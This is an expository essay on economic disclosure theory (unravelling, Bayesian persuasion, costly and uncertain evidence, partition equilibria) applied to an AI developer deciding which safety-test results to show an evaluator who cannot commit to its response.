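# Strategic disclosure of safety information to an evaluator who cannot commit

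## What is the disclosure problem, and what does it mean that the evaluator cannot commit?

A disclosure problem arises when one party knows something that another party needs for a decision, can prove it, and chooses how much of the proof to show. Economists have studied such problems since around 1980, mostly between sellers and buyers. The same problem arises when the developer of an AI system has to satisfy an outside evaluator, such as a regulator, an auditor or a large customer, that the system is safe enough to release.

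Suppose a developer has run ten safety tests on a new system, and the system passed seven. The developer can hand over all ten results, only the seven passes, or nothing. It cannot alter a result, because the evaluator can rerun any test it hears about. The evaluator considers what it received and why it received nothing more, then decides, perhaps on a rating or on the safeguards it will demand before release. It has not promised in advance how it will respond. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled almost the same situation, in which an interested party holds N pieces of data and may report or conceal any of them, but cannot misreport them. His worked example is a salesman facing a customer, and he also mentions a regulated firm facing a regulator.

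### The moves and the evidence

The developer first learns its type, which is the fact about its system that the evaluator does not know. The evaluator has only a prior, a probability distribution over the possible types. The developer then picks a message from those available to its type. The evaluator sees the message but not the type, and chooses an action. If the evaluator imposes a requirement, the developer then either releases the system under that requirement or shelves it.

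The message is hard evidence because the system's true type limits which messages the developer can send. Formally, a message is a set of types that must include the true one. If safety runs from 0 to 1 and the system's true level is 0.7, the developer can show {0.7}, which is the whole truth, [0.5, 1], which means "at least one half", or [0, 1], which is silence. It cannot show [0.8, 1]. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, counted silence as a truthful disclosure because the full set always contains the true type. A seller who puts no label on a box of apples claims only that the number of apples is between zero and the most the box could hold.

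Grossman argued that lies can be left out of the analysis when a buyer can check a statement afterwards at no cost, because an honest seller will guarantee the statement and buyers will ignore any statement that comes without a guarantee. He limited this argument to claims that can be checked, such as a doctor's class standing, and excluded claims such as being the best ulcer doctor in the world. Safety evidence includes both kinds. A pass rate on a named test that the evaluator can repeat is close to hard evidence, but a developer's assurance that its engineers saw nothing worrying is not.

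Evidence can also be more or less flexible. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) calls evidence simple when each type can either prove exactly what it is or stay silent, and rich when each type can prove that it lies in any interval containing it. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) allows any closed set containing the type, so a developer could prove that its level is either 0.2 or 0.7 without revealing which.

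To predict what happens, these economists look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which has four parts:

- Each type of developer sends whichever of its available messages brings the response it likes best.
- After every message, including messages that no type sends, the evaluator takes the action that is best for it under its beliefs at that point.
- The evaluator gives no weight to types that the evidence excludes.
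- Where some types do send a message, the evaluator's belief follows from the prior and the developer's strategy by Bayes' rule. If exactly the types above one half stay silent, for instance, silence tells the evaluator that the type is above one half and nothing more.

Bayes' rule does not determine what the evaluator should believe after a message that no one is expected to send. The evaluator may then hold any belief the evidence allows, and much of the theory depends on this freedom.

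### Cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion

Disclosure is easy to confuse with cheap talk, where messages can be false and don't directly affect the sender's payoff, so every type of developer can send every message. Suppose the evaluator assigns ratings and every developer wants a high one. If two claims led to different ratings, all developers would make the claim with the higher rating, so in equilibrium all claims lead to the same rating. Hard evidence can change the rating because a weak type cannot send the message that proves a developer is strong.

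In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the informed side has an extra power. It publicly chooses a test before anyone knows the result, and the receiver then sees the result undistorted. In the paper's example, a prosecutor and a judge both think a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A fully revealing investigation produces convictions 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt in 3/7 of the cases where he is innocent. It then points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and when it does, the chance of guilt is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of the time, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

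Without the power to commit, a prosecutor who already knows the truth and can only choose which hard evidence to show will prove guilt whenever he can. The judge then reads silence as innocence, and convictions fall back to 30 per cent, losing the 30 percentage points that commitment had added.

For a developer, persuasion would mean registering an evaluation protocol in advance and publishing the results, whatever they are. Kamenica and Gentzkow's clearest real example is the clinical trial, which researchers must register before enrolling any subjects if they want a major medical journal to consider it. They also prove that if the receiver knows which test the sender ran, and the sender's messages are verifiable, allowing the sender to conceal the result doesn't change the equilibrium outcomes. The sender's power comes from choosing the test publicly before knowing the result. In the disclosure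 problem it is too late for that, because the developer already knows its type when it decides what to show.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, place all three models in one framework that varies whether messages are verifiable and the probability that the sender is bound by its publicly announced plan after learning the facts. When that probability is zero, the framework gives cheap talk if messages are unverifiable and disclosure if they are verifiable. When it is one and messages are unverifiable, the framework gives Bayesian persuasion. The theory predicts that more commitment by the sender increases the information conveyed when messages are unverifiable and reduces it when they are verifiable. Both effects appeared in their laboratory experiment. The theory also predicts that verifiable and unverifiable messages convey equal amounts of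 information under full commitment, but in the experiment verifiable messages conveyed more, partly because some senders behaved as if they could not commit at all.

### Two kinds of evaluator

How a developer fares depends heavily on what the evaluator does with the evidence. An assessor gives the system a rating equal to its estimate of the system's safety. In Ali, Kleiner and Zhang's version, the developer's type θ is uniform on [0, 1] and the assessor's loss is the squared distance between its rating and θ. The assessor minimises its expected loss by setting the rating to the mean of θ under its current belief. With no information, the rating is 1/2 and the expected loss is 1/12, the variance of the uniform distribution. With θ known, the loss is zero. The average rating across all types is 1/2 in both cases, so disclosure raises some developers' ratings only by lowering others'. Every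 developer wants to look safe, and the safer ones gain by proving that they are. This leads to unravelling, in which the assessor comes to treat silence as a sign of the lowest safety and every type discloses.

A requirement-setter decides how much to demand before release. A developer facing one wants to seem barely able to carry any safeguards, because it will have to carry more if it evidently can. It least wants to be seen as the highest type, whereas a developer facing an assessor least wants to be seen as the lowest. Complete proof never helps a developer facing a requirement-setter, so many different patterns of disclosure can be stable.

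### The running example

Let *v*, the developer's type, be the heaviest requirement under which the developer would still release the system. It is high when the system is commercially valuable or when safeguards are cheap to fit. The evaluator considers *v* equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and sets a requirement *a*. If *a* is at most *v*, the developer releases the system, and the developer's payoff is *v* − *a* and the evaluator's is *a*. If *a* is greater than *v*, the developer shelves the system and both payoffs are 0.

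With no information about v, the evaluator expects the developer to release with probability 1 − a, so its expected payoff is a(1 − a). This is largest at a = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Developers with v below 1/2 then get nothing and the rest get v − 1/2, an average of 1/8 over all types. If the evaluator knows v, it sets a = v. Every developer then releases but gains nothing, and the evaluator gets v, which averages 1/2.

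| What the evaluator knows | Requirement | Types that release | Developer's average | Evaluator's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prior | 1/2 | v ≥ 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| The exact type | v | all | 0 | 1/2 |

The two averages sum to 3/8 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. The 1/8 difference is what the types below 1/2 would have produced for the two sides combined if the requirement had been light enough for them to release. Cheap talk would leave everybody in the first row, since all developers would make whichever claim brought the lightest requirement.

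This is the monopoly pricing problem from economics with the terms renamed. In the pricing version, which Ali, Lewis and Vasserman use as their opening example, v is a buyer's value for a good, a is the price that a single seller sets, and release is purchase. The arithmetic is the same, but the interpretation fits less well, mainly because a released system can harm third parties. A seller does not mind who buys, and the evaluator in the example likewise prefers any release under a positive requirement, however slight, to no release. An actual regulator may well face systems that it would rather see shelved, and what the developer knows would include how dangerous they are.

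A price is also a transfer, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. A safeguard, by contrast, takes engineering time and delays the developer, and its value to the evaluator can be far more or far less than that burden. The sums of 3/8 and 1/2 therefore don't measure social benefit. The example also assumes that evidence costs nothing to produce, that the developer is certain to have it, that v is fixed whatever the developer does, and that the two sides interact only once. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang note that their results also cover procurement, where a seller's hidden quality affects both its own cost and the buyer's value.

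### What the evaluator cannot do

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender, here the developer, can commit. Whether the receiver, here the evaluator, can commit is a separate question. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) examines what the sender would gain from commitment and cites other work on what the receiver would gain. In the basic disclosure game, neither side can commit. By contrast, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman cite a model by Sher and Vohra in which the seller commits beforehand to a price for each piece of evidence a buyer might present.

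Without such a schedule, the evaluator cannot promise leniency. An assessor's rating is its estimate, and that estimate falls when a developer discloses failed tests, so the assessor cannot promise to disregard them. With a requirement-setter, even a favorable disclosure can hurt the developer. Suppose a developer has v = 0.8, and silence would bring a requirement of 1/2 and leave it 0.3. If the evaluator could commit to demanding only half of whatever a developer proves, this developer would disclose, face a requirement of 0.4 and keep 0.4. But after seeing proof of 0.8, the evaluator does best by demanding 0.8. The developer foresees this and expects disclosure to leave it with nothing.

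Nor can the evaluator make a threat that it would not want to carry out. Suppose it announces that any silent developer will face a requirement of 1, and every developer stays silent anyway. Holding to the announcement would earn it nothing, since almost no type can bear that much, while relenting to 1/2 would earn it 1/4. It relents. A threat to refuse release altogether is weaker still. Refusal earns zero for certain, and unless the evaluator is sure that v is 0, some lower requirement earns more. (Here the omission of third-party harm matters a good deal: an evaluator that expected damage from a release could refuse it and mean it.)

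The demand for 1 after silence is credible only if the evaluator really believes that the silent developer is of type 1. Economists call this scepticism, which means reading a vague or missing disclosure as a sign of whichever type the developer would least like the evaluator to see. A sceptical evaluator takes the action it thinks best, not one meant to punish the developer, and would take the same action had it announced nothing. When every type discloses in equilibrium, no type stays silent, so Bayes' rule does not rule out the sceptical belief, and that belief alone is enough to make silence unattractive.

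## When does a developer reveal everything without any promise?

A developer will reveal all its evidence to an assessor who has promised nothing, provided the assessor can verify the evidence and disclosing it is free. Grossman and Milgrom each published a proof of this in 1981. The proofs rely on conditions that safety evidence often fails to meet.

### Unravelling with five grades

Suppose a system's safety is one of five grades, from 1 (least safe) to 5, and the assessor thinks all five equally likely. The developer knows its grade and can prove it at no cost. The rating is the grade the assessor expects on average.

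If every developer stays silent, silence carries no information and the rating is 3. But a developer with grade 5 can get a 5 by proving its grade, so it won't stay silent. The assessor can work this out, so it rates a silent developer 2.5, the average of grades 1 to 4. A developer with grade 4 then does better by proving its grade, and the same reasoning applies to grades 3 and 2 in turn.

| Grades that might be silent | Rating for silence | Best of these grades | What it does |
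|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 | discloses |
| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 4 | discloses |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 | discloses |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 | discloses |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | gets 1 either way |

A developer with grade 1 may stay silent, but the assessor still knows its grade. The four rounds of disclosure are steps in the assessor's reasoning and don't have to take place. Grossman stressed that buyers need no past experience of a seller, because they can work out which sellers would gain from saying nothing. The argument therefore applies to a new product with no track record.

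Vague statements unravel too, because the evaluator assumes the lowest grade they allow. If a developer proves only that its grade is 2, 4 or 5, the evaluator rates it 2. A developer with a 5 would have proved the 5, and once 5 is ruled out, a developer with a 4 would have proved the 4. In Grossman's apple example, buyers take a label of "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven.

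As Milgrom's proof shows, the result doesn't depend on having five grades or on the grades being equally likely. In any equilibrium, a developer's rating must be at least its true grade, because the developer could always prove that grade. The assessor's ratings are also correct on average across developers, so if one developer got more than its grade, another would have to get less. That second developer would disclose its grade rather than accept the lower rating, so every developer must get exactly its grade.

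The evaluator's inability to commit helps bring about full disclosure. Milgrom pointed out that if a buyer could commit to ignoring the salesman's reports, the salesman might as well report nothing. He set this outcome aside because a buyer who has precise proof has no reason to ignore it. Similarly, an assessor that could bind itself to ignore evidence could keep every rating at 3. Without that power, it will give a 5 to a developer that proves it deserves a 5, which starts the unravelling.

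The proof assumes that the developer has evidence and can show it for free, that the evaluator knows this, that every type of developer wants a higher rating, and that the evaluator is sceptical about anything left out. It also assumes that the evaluator can take in everything the developer might show. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only *k* of the salesman's *N* pieces of data. In the equilibrium he found, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst one reported. An evaluator with time to check three test results out of ten would see the best three and learn only an upper limit on the other seven.

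### The worst-case type

When every type of developer wants to look safer, a sceptical evaluator assumes that a message came from the least safe type that could have sent it. Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, extended the analysis from a single seller and buyer to several informed parties who can make certifiable statements before playing a game with one another, and gave sufficient conditions for them to reveal everything. Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, dropped the requirement that every type wants to push the receiver's action in the same direction.

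*Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* (Mathis, 2008) restates Seidmann and Winter's conditions for full revelation. Both sides' ideal actions must rise with the type, and the gap between them must either keep the same sign or change from the sender wanting less than the receiver to the sender wanting more as the type rises. Mathis illustrates this change with a doctor who reports a diagnosis to a patient, who then decides how much surgery to authorise. Both want more surgery for a worse condition, but the doctor wants less than the patient does in mild cases and more in serious ones. The doctor is therefore tempted to make mild cases sound milder and serious ones more serious. If the patient takes any vague report to mean a middling condition, the doctor gains nothing by being vague.

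If the disagreement ran the other way, a doctor might want the patient to believe that a mild case is serious and that a serious case is mild. Then, whatever the patient inferred from silence, the doctor would prefer to stay silent in at least one of the two cases.

The general idea is the worst-case type. Take all the types that could have sent a given message. One of them is a worst-case type if none of the others would like the evaluator to mistake it for that one, because each prefers the response it would get if the evaluator knew the truth. If the evaluator attributes the message to this type, no developer gains by sending it in place of the truth. Mathis proves that a fully revealing equilibrium exists exactly when two conditions hold:

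- For every message that a developer could send, the evaluator has some reading that makes no possible sender better off than the truth would. The reading can be a worst-case type or a point between the possible types.
- Every type has a message of its own that proves membership of a set in which it is the worst case.

The second condition can hold even if developers cannot prove their exact grades. A developer with grade 3 needs only to prove "at least 3", provided developers with other grades can prove the corresponding claims. But the condition can still fail, as in a model by Fishman and Hagerty, cited by Mathis, in which a sender observes *N* signals, each high or low, and can prove only one of them. With ten signals there are 1,024 possible sets of results and only 20 possible messages, so full revelation is impossible.

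*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) gives a way to check for worst-case types using a graph. Each type is a point, with an arrow to every type it would like to pass for. A worst-case type for a set is a point that no arrow reaches from elsewhere in the set. If the arrows never form a loop, every set has one. If A wants to pass for B, B for C and C for A, a message that all three can send has no worst-case type, because whichever of them the evaluator assumes sent it, another would like to be mistaken for that type.

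If there is a worst-case type, full revelation is an equilibrium, but there may be others. With an assessor, full revelation is the only equilibrium because, as Ali and colleagues put it, every pool of types contains one that strictly prefers to separate. With a requirement-setter, for whom the worst-case type is the highest *v*, there are many other equilibria.

### When the results may not exist

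An assessor can treat silence as a bad sign only if it knows the developer had something to show. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) modelled a sender who may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. For an AI developer, the evidence might be the results of a test it may not have run.

Let safety be uniform on [0, 1], and let the developer have results with probability *q*, whatever its safety. A developer with good results shows them. One with bad results stays silent and hopes to pass for a developer that has none. Call the cutoff between good and bad results *t*. Two groups are then silent:

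- developers without results, who make up 1 − q of the total and have an average safety of 1/2;
- developers with results below *t*, who make up qt and have an average safety of t/2.

The assessor gives silence the average over both groups:

s = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

A developer exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between showing its results and hiding them, so s = t. Substituting and rearranging gives

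qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

The cutoff is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, at q = 1/2 and about 0.24 at q = 0.9. The total share of silent developers, (1 − q) + qt, simplifies to √(1 − q).

| Chance that results exist | Cutoff, and rating for silence | Silent developers | Share of the silent who hide results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
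| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As testing becomes more common, fewer developers are silent, but a silent one is more likely to be hiding something. Unravelling returns only in the limit, when *q* reaches 1. For any lower *q*, developers that have no results are rated too low because others hide theirs. At *q* = 1/2, the systems of developers without results have an average safety of 0.5 but get a rating of 0.41.

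There is only one such equilibrium. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) prove this in *Random Disclosure Costs*, again using the fact that ratings are right on average. If there were two equilibria with different ratings for silence, developers would do better on average in the one with the higher rating. But the average rating must equal the average safety in both.

Uncertainty about evidence can also come from the test itself. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* studies tests that are sometimes inconclusive. In its model, a seller who learns that its good is of low quality says nothing, and so looks the same as a seller whose test was inconclusive.

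The assessor may also know that the developer ran tests but not how many. Milgrom suggested treating the salesman's number of data points as random and unverifiable, but did not pursue it. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a related problem in which a sender publicly commits to one experiment, then privately runs more and shows only the results it likes. The hidden experiments do no harm if the receiver knows the maximum number of extra experiments the sender could run. If the maximum is four, for example, the sender can run four uninformative experiments and publish them all, which proves that it is hiding nothing.

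If the receiver is unsure of the maximum, hidden experiments can undermine the public one. In Dai and colleagues' example, the sender wants the highest possible action, and the receiver chooses 0, 2 or 3 depending on how likely it thinks the good state is. If the public experiment leaves that probability at one half, the receiver chooses 2. The sender could then privately run a decisive experiment and publish it only if it shows the good state. The receiver would choose 3 in the good state and still choose 2 in the bad one. A receiver that suspects this will no longer take the public result at face value.

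Dai and colleagues have drug companies in mind and mention Merck's delay in releasing trial data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. The problem may well be worse for AI systems, because a developer can repeat many evaluations in private at little cost.

### When disclosure is costly

Grossman warned that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly. Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) analyzed disclosure with a fixed cost *c*. For a developer, this cost might come from staff time, outside audits, or revealing details of its methods to competitors.

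Suppose safety is again uniform and every developer has results. If developers with safety below *t* stay silent, silence gets a rating of *t*/2, their average safety. A developer at the cutoff does equally well by disclosing, which yields *t* − *c*, so *t* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, developers below 0.2 stay silent and get a rating of 0.1. With a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

Here, unlike in Dye's model, every silent developer is less safe than every developer that discloses. Developers as a group would be better off if none of them could prove anything. Their average rating is 1/2 whatever they do, but the 80 per cent that disclose each give up the 0.1, which reduces the group's average payoff to 0.42.

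The two frictions together raise the cutoff more than either does alone. If half the developers have no results, the cutoff is 0.41 when disclosure is free and 0.52 when disclosing reduces a developer's payoff by 0.1.

Bertomeu and colleagues combine these models by giving each developer a disclosure cost that only it knows. If the cost is the same for everyone, this is Jovanovic and Verrecchia's model. If it is zero for some developers and infinite for others, this is Dye's model, since having no evidence is equivalent to having an infinite cost of showing it. A developer discloses if its safety minus its cost is at least the rating it would get by staying silent. A developer with mediocre results and a low cost may therefore disclose while a safer one with a high cost does not.

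One test of the random-cost model used forecasts that company managers issue about their own earnings. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which the classical models rule out but random costs allow. The estimated costs were high on average and varied widely.

A disclosure cost does not always stop unravelling either. In the five-grade example with a cost of 0.4, silence would earn only 1.5 even if grades 1 and 2 were both silent. A developer with grade 2 would get 1.6 by disclosing, so it discloses, and silence again reveals grade 1. At a cost of 0.6 there are two equilibria. In one, the assessor takes silence to mean grade 1, so a developer with grade 2 discloses and gets 1.4 rather than 1. In the other, the assessor takes silence to mean either 1 or 2, so that developer stays silent and gets 1.5 rather than 1.4.

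Bertomeu and colleagues argue for the equilibrium in which silence gets the higher rating. Developers with grades 1 and 2 could propose that the assessor treat silence as coming from a mixture of those two grades. Exactly those developers would gain from the proposal, so the assessor has reason to believe it.

They also show that full revelation becomes possible again if developers can visibly spend money on something that provides no evidence of safety. In the uniform example, a developer with safety of 0.05 could reveal its type by spending 0.05. It would then get a rating of 0.05 and be left with nothing. If every developer with safety below 0.1 spent an amount equal to its safety, the average payoff would fall from 0.42 to 0.405, so developers would have little reason to settle on this equilibrium.

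When proof of quality is too expensive, Grossman suggested a warranty against failures that both sides can observe afterwards. A buyer with a full warranty doesn't need to know the quality, and a seller that offers anything less leads buyers to suspect low quality. Similarly, a developer could accept liability for incidents it cannot rule out in advance, but only up to the amount it can pay.

### When silence is ambiguous or the evaluator is naive

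The assessor also has to know whether the developer wants a higher or lower rating. In *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, Onuchic (2022) studies a seller who may profit or lose from selling a particular object, and a buyer who doesn't know which. Silence can then mean bad news from a seller who wants the sale or good news from one who doesn't, so partly uninformative equilibria can exist. A developer selling two systems might be in this position if it earned more from one and wanted customers to avoid the other. If the seller cannot commit to a disclosure rule, it discloses more when its motives are public.

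The scepticism condition applies only to the evaluator. Suppose a naive evaluator gives every silent developer the average grade of 3. Developers with grades 4 and 5 disclose, those with 1 and 2 stay silent, and those with a 3 get the same rating either way. The evaluator overrates silent developers by an average of one grade if those with a 3 stay silent, and by 1.5 grades if they disclose. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people are sceptical enough.

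### When the developer can choose not to test

If unravelling worked perfectly, a legal duty to disclose would be unnecessary, as Grossman concluded for information that is free to disclose. He added that a broad duty can do harm if sellers protect themselves from lawsuits by overwhelming buyers with irrelevant facts. But he thought such a law could be useful when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. An evaluator of a new AI system may not know what to ask either.

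In the models so far, chance determines whether test results exist. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, let the seller decide whether to test, and found that a duty to disclose can make the seller test less.

Suppose the developer doesn't know its system's safety, which is uniform on [0, 1], until it runs a test that costs *k*. The assessor cannot see whether the developer has run the test. If no developer tested, a silent developer would earn 1/2. A developer could then test in secret, show a result above 1/2 and hide one below. It would gain an average of 1/4 half the time, so the test would be worth 1/8 to it. Developers therefore test if *k* is less than 1/8. Because the assessor expects them to test, it assumes that a silent developer got the worst result, so developers disclose everything they find.

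If we add a duty to disclose any result, and developers always obey it, none of them tests. Testing brings an average rating of 1/2 and costs *k*. A developer that doesn't test also gets 1/2, without paying *k*, because the assessor knows that a developer with results would have disclosed them and so believes that a silent one has none. Developers gain *k* on average, while the assessor's expected loss rises from 0 to 1/12.

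The result reverses when developers have other reasons to test. Suppose half of them get results as a by-product of ordinary engineering. Without a duty to disclose, this is Dye's model with q = 1/2, and the assessor's expected loss is 0.057. With a duty and no change in testing, the loss falls to 0.042, because developers with results below 0.41 have to show them. If the duty stopped all testing, the loss would rise to 0.083. The duty helps the assessor as long as at least 31 per cent of developers still test.

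Testing can also be valuable because it lets a developer fix the problems it finds. If repairs raise average safety by *r*, a developer with a duty to disclose tests whenever *r* is greater than *k*, since the assessor's rating will reflect the improvement. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) distinguishes information that is useful in itself from information that only changes the price. When disclosure is voluntary, sellers may spend too much on acquiring information that only changes the price. A duty to disclose removes that incentive but leaves sellers a reason to acquire information that makes the product more valuable.

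If the assessor can see whether a developer has tested, the duty makes no difference. A developer that openly declines to test gets 1/2 with or without it. The assessor cannot commit to giving every untested system the lowest rating, even to encourage testing, because its honest estimate of such a system is 1/2. When testing is secret, the lowest rating becomes credible because the assessor believes that a silent developer is withholding a bad result. Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, finds the same pattern in a model where the sender learns in secret and has limited ability to misreport. The receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything that the sender discovers.

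Onuchic finds a similar drawback to making a seller's motives public. The buyer then interprets silence more accurately, but the seller chooses to learn less about its products, because learning was valuable partly because it helped the seller steer buyers towards the more profitable ones.

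## Why are there many equilibria when the evaluator sets requirements afterwards?

Unravelling starts with an assessor because the best developer in any silent group gains by proving its grade. No developer gains this way when facing a requirement-setter, because one that proves its type is left with a payoff of zero. A developer can always get zero by shelving its system, so a vaguer message never leaves it worse off than full disclosure.

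Suppose every developer stays silent and the evaluator demands 1/2. A developer with v = 0.9 keeps 0.4 and would lose it by proving its type. A developer with v = 0.3 shelves its system and gets zero. It would also get zero if it proved its type and released, so it is indifferent. No developer would gain by revealing its type.

The developer with v = 0.3 might instead prove only that v is at most 0.4. If the evaluator thought that all types up to 0.4 were equally likely to send this message, it would demand 0.2, and the developer would keep 0.1. Silence is therefore an equilibrium only if the evaluator is sceptical, meaning that it takes "at most 0.4" to come from the highest type that could have sent it, 0.4. The developer then gains nothing from the partial proof.

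The same scepticism supports the opposite outcome, in which every developer proves v exactly. If a developer sends a vaguer message, the evaluator assumes the highest possible type and demands at least v. So total silence and full disclosure are both equilibria, with many others between them.

### The halving partition

Suppose we divide the values of v into the ranges 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4, and so on, and each developer proves only which range contains its v.

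| Message | Share of developers | Requirement | Developer's average in the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1/2, 1] | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| [1/4, 1/2] | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| [1/8, 1/4] | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The evaluator demands the lower end of each segment. In a segment from *l* to *h*, a requirement *a* leads a fraction (h − a)/(h − l) of the developers to release, so the evaluator expects a(h − a)/(h − l), which is largest at a = h/2. When *l* is h/2, the evaluator would lose more from shelved systems by setting a higher requirement than it would gain from the systems still released.

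Weighted by each segment's share, the developers' average payoff is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 + … = 1/6, and the evaluator's is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Both do better than under silence, where they get 1/8 and 1/4. Developers above 1/2 face the same requirement as under silence, so the whole gain comes from those below 1/2, who now release their systems instead of shelving them. Three messages, [1/2, 1], [1/4, 1/2] and [0, 1/4], are enough for most of this gain, with averages of 0.164 and 0.328.

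To check that this is an equilibrium, take a developer with v = 0.3. The only message in use that it can truthfully send is [1/4, 1/2], which leaves it 0.05. Any other message it could truthfully send contains 0.3, so the highest type in that message is at least 0.3. A sceptical evaluator would then demand at least 0.3, and the developer would lose its 0.05. The same reasoning covers every other type. A developer exactly on a boundary, such as v = 1/2, can send either of two messages and picks the one with the lower requirement, but such developers have probability zero and don't affect the evaluator's beliefs.

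Glode, Opp and Zhang (2017), in *Voluntary Disclosure in Bilateral Transactions*, found the same kind of mutual gain. When an informed party faces a counterparty with market power, its best verifiable disclosure is partial. Every worthwhile trade then takes place, because the counterparty has less reason to demand so much that some types refuse. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, summarise a related result by Pram (2021), that verifiable evidence raises welfare when some types would be excluded without it. The running example meets this condition, since half of all developers are excluded when none disclose.

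Scepticism requires the evaluator to know how high v can go. Francetich and Schipper study a buyer who has not thought of some of the cost levels a supplier might have. If the buyer overlooks only low-cost suppliers, no supplier mentions them, because doing so would make every supplier look worse. An evaluator that has not considered that v could exceed 0.6 is in much the same position, since no developer gains by pointing this out.

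### When evidence is all or nothing

The halving partition requires that a developer can prove something about v without proving its exact value. If a developer can only prove v exactly or say nothing, it can't gain from disclosure.

Let *a* be the requirement that follows silence. Every developer with v above *a* stays silent, because it keeps something that way and would keep nothing if it offered proof. The evaluator therefore gets a(1 − a) from the silent developers. If *a* were below 1/2, the evaluator could get more, 1/4, by requiring 1/2 instead. So *a* is at least 1/2, and developers average at most 1/8, the average they would get if they could prove nothing.

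Developers may get much less. Suppose all developers with types below 0.8 prove their types. The evaluator then knows that a silent developer's type is between 0.8 and 1, and sets a requirement of 0.8. No developer below 0.8 gains by staying silent, since it couldn't bear that requirement. The average payoff is 0.02 for developers and 0.48 for the evaluator.

Francetich and Schipper report that Ali, Lewis and Vasserman found that the informed side can benefit from disclosing before it receives an offer, but that the benefit depends on whether it can disclose only part of its information. A developer facing a single evaluator therefore benefits more from a certificate with several grades than from an audit report that it must either publish in full or withhold.

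### The triangle of payoffs

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, asked which average payoffs are possible for a seller and its buyers if the seller can receive any information whatsoever about what the buyers would pay. Their answer, carried over to the running example, is every pair that meets three conditions:

- The developer averages at least 0, because it can shelve the system.
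- The evaluator averages at least 1/4, because it can ignore whatever it has learned and demand 1/2.
- The two averages sum to at most 1/2, because a release is worth v to the two sides together, and v averages 1/2.

With the developer's average on the horizontal axis and the evaluator's on the vertical axis, the possible pairs fill a right-angled triangle with corners at (0, 1/4), (1/4, 1/4) and (0, 1/2). Every system is released at points on the sloping side, which runs from (0, 1/2) down to (1/4, 1/4). Silence gives the midpoint of the base, (1/8, 1/4), and full disclosure gives the top corner. The halving partition gives (1/6, 1/3), two thirds of the way down the slope.

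Halving gives developers at least as high an average as any other division of the types into intervals. Getting closer to the corner at (1/4, 1/4) requires some high types to share a message with low ones. Suppose developers can prove the statement "v is either between 0.3 and 0.5 or at least 0.9", and every developer for whom it is true sends it. Those between 0.5 and 0.9 prove that they are in that interval, and those below 0.3 halve as before.

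The odd statement covers 30 per cent of developers. If the evaluator responds by requiring 0.3, all of them release, which adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to its average. If it requires 0.9, only the top tenth of all developers release, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Any other requirement gives it less, so it is indifferent between these two, and its overall average is 0.32 either way. Developers average 0.18 overall if it requires 0.3, which is more than they get under halving, but 0.10 if it requires 0.9, which is less than they get under silence. Both outcomes are equilibria, and developers send the same messages in each.

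Both ends of the base come from taking this idea to its limit, where the evaluator is indifferent in every segment between demanding 1/2 and demanding the exact v of any developer in that segment. Its average payoff is then 1/4, the same as if it always demanded 1/2. If it always picks the lightest of these requirements, every system is released and developers get the remaining 1/4. If it always picks the heaviest, the few developers that release keep nothing, and the rest shelve their systems.

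### Disclosure can reach the whole triangle

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris did not specify where the seller's information would come from. According to Ali and colleagues, Bergemann and Morris later cautioned against treating the corner that is best for buyers as the work of a real designer. Such a designer would have to know every buyer's value and commit to revealing only part of that information, and individual buyers would have no incentive to report their values honestly.

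A pair of average payoffs is achievable if some information structure produces it. An information structure is any rule, possibly random, that links the developer's type to a signal the evaluator sees before acting. Ali and colleagues prove in *From Design to Disclosure* that the disclosure game, which has no designer to choose this rule, has equilibria with payoffs arbitrarily close to every achievable pair. Every equilibrium's payoffs are also achievable, because a developer's disclosure strategy is itself an information structure. Equilibrium payoffs therefore come arbitrarily close to every point of the triangle, and none lie outside it.

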